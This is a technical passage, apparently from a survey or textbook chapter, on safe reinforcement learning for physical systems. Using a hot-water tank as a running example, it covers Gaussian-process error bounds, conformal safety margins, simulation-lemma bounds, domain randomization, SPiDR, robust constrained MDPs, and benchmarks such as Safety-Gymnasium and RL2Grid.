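$$|f(x,u)-\mu(x,u)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x,u).$$

Here $f$ is the plant's true response. The factor $\beta$ depends on the noise, the amount of data and a number $B$ that the engineer must supply. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$. The kernel defines this norm, which measures how large and irregular $f$ is.

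Data can show that a proposed $B$ is too small but cannot show that it is large enough, because the true function could have a narrow spike between two measured temperatures. An engineer can often derive a Lipschitz constant from physical quantities such as the burner's rated power and the smallest mass of water it heats, but $B$ has no comparable physical meaning, which makes it harder to justify.

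The kernel can also be wrong. Schoellig and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to a wavy road profile with a stretch of missing measurements. The uncertainty widened over that stretch when the settings were suitable, but wrong settings gave inaccurate predictions with uncertainty bands that were too narrow. In a related simulation, a car crossing this terrain broke its speed limit when the controller used only the mean prediction. Adding a margin of two standard deviations prevented the violations but raised the control cost. Data from the missing stretch then reduced this cost without causing violations.

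### Growing a region that is already safe

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses such bounds to enlarge a region in which a controller is known to be safe. The method assumes a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For the tank, $v$ could be the squared distance from 70 °C. If every step from a state in the region where $v\le c$ decreases $v$, the plant stays in that region and eventually settles at the target.

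The algorithm requires this decrease even for the worst outcome within the error bound. Suppose the tank is at 78 °C and the model predicts 77.5 ± 0.3 °C for the next step. The worst case is 77.8 °C, which is closer to the target, so 78 °C passes. At 82 °C, where there are fewer data, the model predicts 81.4 ± 0.9 °C. The tank might reach 82.3 °C, so 82 °C fails. The algorithm then collects data where it is most uncertain inside the safe region. These data narrow the error bounds, and the algorithm uses the narrower bounds to update the policy and enlarge the region, much as Yang and colleagues enlarge their feasible zone.

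The proof assumes known bounds on smoothness, a valid Lyapunov function, and an initial policy that is safe near the target. Mechanical energy is often a good candidate for the Lyapunov function. The initial policy could be the plant's existing controller, but years of logs with no safety violations are evidence only that it handled the disturbances that occurred in those years.

In a simulated test, the algorithm learned to balance a pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 data points the estimated safe region had grown considerably while remaining inside the true one. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta=2$ because the theoretical value was too conservative. With this setting, the check is reliable with high probability for each state separately but not for all states together, which is a weaker guarantee than the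 theorem's.

The method in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* collects all its data before learning starts. It places a grid over the states and records one transition from each grid point, using an action that pushes the robot away from danger strongly enough. The grid spacing and the known Lipschitz constants then determine a safety index for which an acceptable action always exists.

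For a simulated two-joint arm near a wall, the method needed a grid of 2,516 samples. Because the arm has four state variables, halving the grid spacing would require about 16 times as many. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of samples, so it would increase about 4,000 times. The theory also assumes noise-free measurements. On a real plant, someone would have to bring the machine to every grid point, including those close to the wall.

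The method switched to an approximate model, a deep Gaussian process, for the larger Safety Gym tasks. It had about 1% as many violations as an unprotected learner on these tasks, but the guarantee no longer held because the error bound it relied on did not apply.

### Learning during uninterrupted operation

Wendl and colleagues left open how to learn safely from one continuous run. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem under strong assumptions. The algorithm keeps all plant models that fit the data and the assumed bounds. It accepts a plan only if, under every one of these models, the plant stays within its limits and can return to a known safe set.

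To learn something new, the plan must also lead to a poorly known state under at least one of these models. The plant then either reaches that state and provides a useful measurement, or ends up elsewhere and shows where the model was wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plant satisfies its limits at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of steps.

The proof needs a known $B$, a known maximum disturbance, and an initial safe set in which the controller can steer the plant from any state to any other. The largest disturbance in the tank's log is only a lower limit on the true maximum. An engineer could instead estimate the maximum by adding up the heat demand of all the production lines that might trip together. Prajapat and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated drone and racing car. The algorithm accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as either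 a controller that didn't learn or one that explored first and optimised later.

An engineer who is unsure about $B$ would choose a large value, but this can be extremely expensive. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the full set of models with $M$ random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, and requires the policy to be safe on all of them. At least one function is close to the real plant with probability $1-\delta$ if

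$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi)}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\varphi$ grows as the required closeness increases. With four state variables and $\delta=5\%$, $B=2$ requires about 9,000 functions and $B=4$ about 240 trillion, even with $\varphi$ left out. The method works with far fewer in practice, but then the proof doesn't apply. The proof also covers only the expected cost of each episode, not every step.

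The same study includes a test on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around a stack of tyres while making 60 control decisions per second. The learner started from recordings of the real car. It improved on its initial policy, and its collision cost, averaged over three repetitions, stayed within the budget throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs. The car experiment used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so it is evidence for the general approach but not for the theorem.

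### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids the need for $B$ by using the model's past errors directly. Later chapters of a safety case may use it to certify a finished policy, but it can also adjust a safety filter during operation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, add a margin $S$ to the barrier inequality:

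$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t)+S .$$

Suppose the filter has recorded 100 errors in its predictions of this inequality, and the next error must have at most a 2% chance of exceeding $S$. Setting $S$ to the 99th smallest recorded error meets this limit, whatever kind of model made the predictions.

This requires the errors to be exchangeable, so their order must carry no information. The assumption fails if the tank ran between 60 and 75 °C while the filter collected errors and is now approaching 85 °C. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that increases the margin whenever an error exceeds it and otherwise slowly reduces it. Over time, the share of errors above the margin approaches 2%, provided the margin can grow without limit.

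At 480 decisions a day, a 2% rate means about ten errors a day exceed the margin. Not every such error causes a violation, but these errors may cluster near the temperature limit, and the margin grows only after an error exceeds it. The theorem by Zhou and colleagues assumes that the margin holds with a fixed probability at each step, which the adaptive rule doesn't ensure by itself.

In simulation, a cart balancing a pole stayed safe throughout training in all 100 runs with the margin, compared with 19 of 100 without it. A quadrotor stayed safe in 98 runs with the margin and in none without it. Both filters started from a physical model with incorrect parameters, such as a cart mass 50% too high, and learned the remaining error. Most failures without the margin were narrow, so a small correction was enough. An engineer can check a margin of this kind by sorting the logged errors by temperature,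 but a plant that has always run safely will have few entries near 85 °C.

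## How simulator error turns into constraint violations

A simulator's predictions will differ slightly from the plant's logs. Each simulated step starts from the result of the last one, so even small errors can build up. As a result, a policy that stays within its violation budget in the simulator may exceed it on the plant.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns an error per step into a bound on the total cost. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. The lemma measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the simulator and the plant in the probability of any set of next states. If the hot-water tank has a 2% chance of passing 85 °C in the next step in the simulator and the true chance is 3%, the total variation is at least 1%.

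Suppose the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and the cost per step lies between 0 and $c_{max}$. For a fixed policy, let $V_{real}(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards on the plant, and $V_{sim}(s)$ the same quantity in the simulator. Neither can exceed $c_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the total if every step has the maximum cost. The cost of the current step is the same in both, so any difference comes from the next state $s'$:

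$$V_{real}(s)-V_{sim}(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{real}[V_{real}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{sim}[V_{real}(s')]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{sim}\big[V_{real}(s')-V_{sim}(s')\big].$$

The first term is the new error from this step. The simulator misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability, and each misplaced outcome changes the future cost by at most $c_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is the error from all later steps. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $V_{real}$ and $V_{sim}$ in any state, the second term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta\le\gamma\varepsilon c_{max}/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

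$$\big|C_{real}(\pi)-C_{sim}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose each violation has a cost of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so the discounted cost covers roughly 100 steps, or five hours for the tank. An error of 1% per step gives a bound of 99, which is almost uninformative because the maximum possible cost is 100. An error of 0.01% per step gives a bound of about 1.

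The bound is loose because its proof allows the simulator to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. At least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. With the same cost function on both sides, their bound is

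$$c_{max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

This gives about 50 for an error of 1%, and still about 1 for an error of 0.01%. Lobel and Parr also prove that no better bound follows from $\varepsilon$ alone, using a pair of two-state systems that reach it exactly. In the tank example, one system might be a simulator in which the temperature always stays within its limits, and the other a plant whose valve has a 1% chance per step of jamming open permanently, so that the simulated cost is zero but the real cost is about 50.

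An engineer could use the bound as a safety margin. With an error of 0.01% and a budget of 5, a policy trained to a budget of 4 would meet the real budget. With an error of 1%, the margin would be ten times the budget. But confirming an error as small as 0.01% is hardly possible. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 trials on average to occur once. Running that many trials for each of the tank's 3,240 state-action pairs would take about 185 years at 480 decisions a day.

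### Why a policy finds the errors

These are worst-case bounds, and errors in random directions would partly cancel out. But training picks the policy with the best simulated result, and some of that result may come from simulator errors.

Suppose two equally profitable policies for running the tank each cause six violations a day in reality. The simulator predicts four for the first and eight for the second, so its average error is zero. With a budget of five violations a day, the learner rejects the second policy and keeps the first, which then exceeds the budget on the real plant. The constraint therefore favors policies whose violations the simulator understates over those whose violations it overstates.

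Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the corresponding effect on the reward simulation optimization bias. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward in $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and $J(\pi)$ its average over all the plants those parameters could describe. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big]\ge\max_\pi J(\pi),$$

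even if $\hat J_n(\pi)$ is correct on average for each policy separately. For example, suppose all 81 settings of the Darmstadt controller really cost the same, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one euro. The setting that looks cheapest will then look about 2.40 euros cheaper than it is.

The expected bias usually shrinks, and never grows, as the number of simulators increases. Muratore and colleagues estimate this bias to decide when to stop training. Their policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, and worked on the real devices without further training. The estimate assumes that the real device comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it accounts for sampling error but not for physics errors shared by all the simulators.

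A simulator's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model may be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on recorded data but needs an extra term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. A digital twin calibrated on the old controller's logs may be excellent at 70 °C and poor at 84 °C, and a new policy will run at 84 °C if that saves fuel.

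Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent, a policy chosen to maximize the difference between real and simulated reward. The simulator then learns from data collected by running that policy. The paper proves that finding this policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. In its experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that matter to a policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. An engineer could do the same for cost instead of reward, but the method needs real transitions from the places where the simulator is most wrong, which for the tank could be just below 85 °C.

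### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization is a common way to make a policy less dependent on one simulator's errors. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Engineers build a simulator, calibrate it, and choose a range for each uncertain parameter, such as friction. At the start of every episode, the program draws a new value from each range. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the draws, and engineers then run it on the plant without further training. Al Rafi and colleagues compare this method with other remedies on simulated traffic signals.

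The policy often has memory, for example because it is a recurrent neural network. Suppose the same burner setting is right for a well-mixed tank and wrong for a layered one. A policy that receives only the present temperature must apply the same setting to both. A policy with memory can infer the type of tank from how fast the water warms, and adjust the setting. This takes time, and on the plant the policy may break a limit before it has adjusted.

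Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how well such a policy transfers. They measure its shortfall, which is how much less reward it earns on the plant than the best policy for that plant would. Their set contains $M$ simulators, one of which is identical to the plant. In each of them, some policy can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. Over a run of $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the shortfall is at most a constant times

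$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)} .$$

The proof first constructs a policy that uses memory to identify the plant while controlling it. This policy's shortfall is at most some number $K$ in every simulator. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average reward across the $M$ simulators, so its average shortfall is also at most $K$, and its total shortfall is at most $MK$. In the worst case, all of this shortfall occurs in the one simulator that matches the plant.

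The shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, but this can take a very long time. With 10 simulators and $D=20$, and ignoring the constant, the bound for one day of 480 steps is about 40,000, although the reward for the day can't exceed 480. The bound drops below the maximum reward only after about 41 years. A similar bound for continuous parameter ranges has in its denominator the probability of drawing a simulator close to the plant. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real plant, but they make simulators close to it rarer, which weakens the bound.

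These results concern only reward, so they don't limit the number of violations. An engineer can add a constraint that keeps the average number of violations across all simulators within a budget. But, as with reward, an acceptable average can include a very bad result in one simulator. With 20 equally likely simulators and a budget of 5 violations, a policy could meet the constraint with 100 violations in one simulator and none in the other 19. If the plant resembles that one simulator, the tank will always be outside its limits.

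Real cost can also exceed the average across simulators because all the simulators share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every simulator is almost exactly right. After one step, the system moves permanently to either a state with reward and a cost of 1 per step or a state with no reward and no cost. Suppose the action with the higher expected reward leads to the first state with a probability of 51% in every simulator but 52% in reality. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expected cost is 50.49 in simulation and 51.48 in reality. If the budget is 50.49, domain randomization chooses this action and exceeds the budget, whichever simulators it draws.

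### SPiDR: a penalty for disagreement

The SPiDR algorithm, proposed by As and colleagues, adds a safety margin to domain randomization. The margin is larger for states and actions where the simulators' predictions are less reliable.

They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, because total variation is a poor measure for physical quantities. If the simulator predicts exactly 70.40 °C and the tank reaches exactly 70.41 °C, the total variation is 100%, the same as if the tank had reached 90 °C. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift that would make the predicted outcomes match the real ones. In this example it is 0.01 °C.

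Let $\xi$ stand for the parameters of one simulator, and $W_\xi(s,a)$ for the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and the plant's behaviour. The real cost then satisfies

$$C_{real}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

The inner average on the right covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulator $\xi$. $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the plant's expected future cost can change per unit of state. If a one-degree difference changes that cost by at most 0.5 and the predictions are off by 0.02 °C on average, the real cost is at most 1 above the simulated one. With an average error of 0.2 °C, it could be up to 10 above. Errors in states that the policy never visits in the simulator don't affect this bound, which makes it more useful than the simulation lemma.

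However, no such constant exists if the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at 85 °C, because the costs just below and just above the limit differ by 1 however close the temperatures are. An engineer can avoid this by letting the cost rise gradually, for example from 0 at 84 °C to 1 at 85 °C.

The error term contains the plant's true behaviour, so nobody can calculate it in advance. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators:

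1. It draws many sets of parameters and runs the current policy in each simulator.
2. At every step, it also enters the same state and action into $n$ further simulators with different parameters.
3. It calculates the variance of their predicted next states, added up over all state variables. This is the disagreement $v(s,a)$.
4. It adds $\lambda\,v(s,a)$ to the cost of the step, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.
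5. It trains the policy with any method for constrained MDPs, so that the average penalised cost stays within the budget.

Suppose the tank is at 84 °C with the burner on. Half of the simulators predict 84.4 °C for the next step and half predict 84.8 °C, so the variance is 0.04. With $\lambda=10$, this adds 0.4 to the step's cost, even if no simulator predicts a violation. If the predictions differ by only a tenth as much, the added cost is 0.004. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends strongly on unknown parameters.

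The main theorem states that the policy meets the budget on the plant if the penalty is at least as large as the error term for the worst simulator, in every state and action. A second theorem relates the disagreement to this error. With high probability,

$$\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a)\le C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon_{KL}+(\text{terms that vanish as } n \text{ grows}).$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\varepsilon_{KL}$ is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the plant and of each simulator from the simulators' combined prediction. The proof also assumes a minimum spread between the predictions in every state. With that spread, a large enough $\lambda$ can also cover the $\varepsilon_{KL}$ term, but choosing it requires knowing the mismatch with the plant.

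### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran five trials per policy on a real remote-controlled race car and ten on a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its area, and faster collisions had a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow speed commands and received a cost of 1 at every step in which a joint was beyond 75% of its limit in either direction.

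With plain domain randomization, both robots met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on hardware. With SPiDR, both met it on hardware as well. The quadruped earned about as much reward with SPiDR as with domain randomization. The car earned more with SPiDR, because with domain randomization it drove faster and often overshot the goal. The quadruped results followed the same pattern with a second learning algorithm. With RAMU, a robust method trained in a single simulator with its default settings, the quadruped followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the others, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling.

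Using a smaller budget in simulation did not replace the penalty. On the real car, policies trained with smaller budgets came closer to the limit but still exceeded it. Even with a simulated budget of zero, the learner failed to find a policy that met the constraint. In a simulated version of the car task, policies trained with domain randomization also exceeded the limit, whether the throttle parameters were drawn from 0.4 to 0.6 or from the wider range of 0.1 to 0.9.

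The hardware results are good evidence that the penalty reduces average cost, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. Both costs jump at a boundary, so neither meets the Lipschitz condition. To choose $\lambda$, As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value on the real robot and lowering it until the cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is high enough, and the engineer relies on knowledge of the simulator to choose it. The trials also reveal little about rare failures, because a failure that occurs in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten trials.

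### Effects that every simulator omits

Disagreement among the simulators shows which predictions depend on the parameters that vary, but it can't reveal an effect that all the simulators leave out. Suppose the simulated tanks differ in volume, insulation and burner power, but none of them includes the hot water that remains in the pipes after the burner stops. At 84.8 °C with the burner off, they all predict that the tank will cool slightly, so their disagreement and the penalty are both close to zero. But the water in the pipes heats the real tank past 85 °C.

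The theorem excludes this case by assumption. If the plant can reach a state that the simulators give zero probability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, so no finite $\varepsilon_{KL}$ exists. Adding more simulators of the same kind doesn't help, because the $\varepsilon_{KL}$ term stays the same as $n$ grows.

The penalty may still help if the omitted effect occurs where the simulators disagree for other reasons. In a simulation-only test with the race car, As and colleagues trained policies in simulators that used a simple model without tyre forces, then tested them in one that included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. SPiDR was the only method that met the budget, probably because differences in throttle strength matter most at high speed, where tyre forces matter too, so a policy that avoids conditions where the simulators disagree also avoids skidding. In five other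 simulated tasks, the test varied properties that had been fixed in training, such as friction or body length. SPiDR met the budget in all five tasks, and plain domain randomization met it in none.

A comparison by another group gave less favourable results. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, tested several methods in altered simulators on two tasks. In PointGoal2, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the driving task an automated car follows another vehicle. All the methods except nominal training aim to tolerate differences between simulator and plant:

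| Method | PointGoal2 cost (budget 10) | PointGoal2 reward | Driving cost (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator only | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 |
| Robust training against disturbed observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 |

SPiDR reduced the cost in PointGoal2 by more than two thirds compared with domain randomization, but its average cost was still slightly over the budget. It also earned about half the reward, and the robot sometimes stopped completely to avoid costs. Han and Feng's own method starts cautiously, estimates the plant's properties from data collected after deployment, and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. It met both budgets, but its safety argument also depends on the real plant being within the range of the simulated ones.

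### Planning for the worst plant in a stated set

A robust constrained MDP replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all plausible transition probabilities, for instance those consistent with past data. The policy must then satisfy

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} C_P(\pi)\le d ,$$

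and among the policies that do, the learner looks for the one with the highest worst-case reward. Suppose a policy has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 14 in four simulated tanks. Its average is 5, so domain randomization with a budget of 5 accepts it. The robust constraint rejects it because of the fourth tank. If the real plant is in the set, its expected cost is within the budget. As in any constrained MDP, the guarantee covers only expected cost.

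The shape of the set affects how cautious the policy has to be. Many algorithms require a rectangular set, in which the worst case can be different for each state and action. This makes the calculation much easier, but it can combine behaviours that no real plant has together. A real tank mixes either well or badly, but a rectangular set allows the water to mix badly whenever the burner is on, so that it heats quickly, and well whenever the burner is off, so that it cools slowly. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021) notes that enlarging a general set to make it rectangular raises the upper bound on the worst-case cost. The policy then gives up reward to guard against behaviour that a real tank cannot have.

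Robust constraints also cause a problem for Lagrangian methods. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward gives an ordinary learning problem when there is only one plant. But in a set of plants, the lowest reward may occur in one and the highest cost in another, so the combined score doesn't describe any single plant. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct an example with two states and one uncertain probability in which strong duality fails, so even the best multiplier gives a different optimal value from the original constrained problem. A Lagrangian method may therefore miss the best safe policy, although Ma and colleagues note that it can sometimes still succeed.

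Their own algorithm works directly on the constrained problem, without a multiplier. In a grid world and a simulated car on a hill, it kept to the worst-case limits, while the version that ignored model uncertainty could break them. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) instead sets a target for the operating cost and looks for the policy whose worst-case excess over any limit, including that target, is smallest. For the tank, it might first check whether any policy can keep fuel costs below 100 euros a day and violations below five in every plant in the set. If one can, it lowers the target to 90 euros, and so on until no policy succeeds.

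Robust methods are harder to scale to large problems than domain randomization, but their main assumption is easier to check. A test engineer can measure whether a vehicle's braking performance falls within a stated range, whereas the right value of $\lambda$ has no direct physical meaning. The uncertainty set still has to cover the relevant effects. If an engineer builds it by varying the parameters of one simulator, and that simulator doesn't model hot water in the pipes, the worst case will omit it too. Adding every conceivable fault to avoid such omissions would leave no policy that satisfies the constraint, because one such fault is a burner that can't be switched off.

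## Benchmark tests inside a simulator

The guarantees described so far hold under stated assumptions, but most don't establish how well a method performs on a given task. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks for comparing methods under the same conditions. They usually train and test a method in the same simulator, so the results don't measure the sim-to-real gap.

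### Safety Gym and its successor

Research on safe exploration had no standard set of tasks before OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Its 18 main environments include button-pressing tasks as well as the goal and pushing tasks already described. Each environment scores hazards and collisions separately from the reward for progress. The layout changes at random before every episode, so the learner cannot memorise a route.

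Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend judging a method by the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the average cost over all of training. The last of these shows how much damage the robot does while it learns. To their surprise, CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods, even though it checks the cost limit at every update. One possible reason is that CPO has to approximate its update, which sometimes produces a bad step.

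*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots and new tasks, including some in which a simulated body must run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Eight methods were trained with a cost limit of 25 per episode and compared with ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In the six speed-limit tasks, only 4 of the 48 results exceeded the cost limit. In the 20 navigation tasks, which are much more random, 87 of 160 did. A Lagrangian version of PPO did best in the navigation tasks, exceeding the cost limit in 6 of them, while the two worst methods each exceeded it in 13.

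In the five tasks with buttons, none of the eight methods with a cost limit earned more than 27% of ordinary PPO's reward, and 27 of the 40 results still exceeded the limit. When the robot was a racing car, all eight methods exceeded the limit and earned almost no reward.

Filters have done better in these environments. The implicit safe set algorithm and Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter both had zero violations. But the two studies used different tasks and different kinds of filter, so they don't show which way of correcting an action is best.

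### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of correcting actions, using the same safe set for each. Suppose the hot-water tank has a cooler as well as a burner, so the controller can choose anything from −100 to 100 kilowatts. At the moment only −50 to 50 is safe, and the policy proposes 80.

- **Replacement** discards the proposal and substitutes a safe action that need not resemble it. This can be a random value between −50 and 50, or the choice of a fallback controller.
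- **Projection** solves an optimisation problem to find the closest safe action, which is 50.
- **Masking** restricts the policy's choices in advance. If the policy picks from a list, the program removes the unsafe entries. If it picks a number, the program rescales the whole range, so 80 becomes 40. A proposal of 30 becomes 15, although 30 was already safe.

The main test was a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it around. Krasowski and colleagues combined each method with five learning algorithms and trained every combination ten times. No protected policy had a violation. The following results are for three of the algorithms. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

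| Learning algorithm | Violation rate without protection | Reward without protection | Replacement (random) | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Protection greatly increased the reward for the first two algorithms, probably because the reward is higher the closer the quadrotor stays to its target, and the safe set keeps it nearby. The third algorithm learned to hover safely without protection, and every kind of protection in the table reduced its reward. The test therefore doesn't show whether safety generally reduces reward.

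Replacement was best on average over the five algorithms, but each method came first among the protected ones in one row of the table. With continuous PPO, the differences were similar to the standard deviations (0.06 to 0.10). Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement mainly because it is simple and performs well. With projection, small rounding errors could leave the optimisation without a solution, and moving an action only to the edge of the safe range often left few safe actions at the next step.

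Performance also depends on what the learner receives after a correction. A small penalty for each correction gave the best results for both replacement and projection. For PPO with discrete actions and projection, it raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and reduced corrections from 46% of steps to 2%. Recording the corrected action as if the policy had chosen it worked badly for PPO, which assumes that its training data come from its current policy. With replacement and continuous actions, the filter then corrected 86% of steps, compared with 23% when the learner recorded its original proposals.

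### Keeping a simulated power grid running

Power grids are much larger systems than a hovering quadrotor, which has six state variables and a safe set that a computer can calculate in advance. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) designed *RL2Grid*, a benchmark for controlling power grids, together with grid operators including RTE in France and 50Hertz in Germany. It uses RTE's simulator Grid2Op and has grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The controller must keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, through planned maintenance and, on some grids, sudden line failures.

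The benchmark has 39 tasks of two types. In 32 of them, the controller changes the grid's layout by switching lines on or off or moving equipment between the two connection points in a substation. These changes cost almost nothing, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 55 possible rearrangements, and a large one can have over 65,000. The easiest level therefore offers only 50 actions, which Marchesini and colleagues selected by simulation. In the other seven tasks, the controller adjusts the output of power plants, which is expensive.

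Another 64 tasks add one of two constraints to the switching tasks. The first assigns a cost whenever the grid fails to meet demand or splits into separate parts, and limits the total cost to zero. Operators treat this as a hard constraint, but the benchmark uses a cost limit so that standard constrained methods can handle it. The second limits the total number of line overloads and automatic disconnections. A line disconnects automatically if its overload lasts more than two steps.

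The following scores are for the easiest level of the switching tasks, without constraints. A score of 1 means that the grid ran for the whole month:

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, line failures, batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

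Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule uses these periods to restore the original layout one substation at a time, as human operators prefer. The two rules improved the scores considerably, but even the best score on a larger grid amounts to less than nine days. Without the rules, two other standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, scored at most 0.17 on any grid.

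On the smallest grid, a Lagrangian version of PPO, which adds a constraint, controlled the grid poorly and caused more severe overloads than learners without a constraint. It still often exceeded its cost limits. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that it failed to learn how to avoid overloads because it struggled to learn the task at all. They expected some scores to improve with better settings, and each training run had a limit of 48 hours on ordinary processors. The results fairly represent standard methods with modest computing power, but they are not an upper limit on what learning can achieve.

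### A filter that simulates each switch first

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a safety filter to a grid controller. A high-level policy chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. The filter simulates this choice one step ahead before it takes effect. If any line would be above 98% of its capacity, the filter makes the controller do nothing instead.

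Malik trained the policy on a 14-substation grid and tested it in 20 runs, each with a forced line failure. A run lasted at most 200 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Overrides per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The ordinary policy survived longer with the filter, but lines still reached 114% of capacity on average, so the filter didn't enforce a hard constraint. A line failure can overload other lines before the controller acts, and taking no action isn't guaranteed to be safe. The filter also checks only the next step, so it can let the grid reach a state from which an overload is unavoidable.

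The hierarchical controller never failed in this test, but the filter probably contributed little to that result. It averaged 0.25 overrides per run, or five across all 20 runs, so the policy must have avoided overloads on its own in at least 15 of them. Malik didn't report a stress test of the hierarchical policy without the filter, which would have separated the policy's effect from the filter's.

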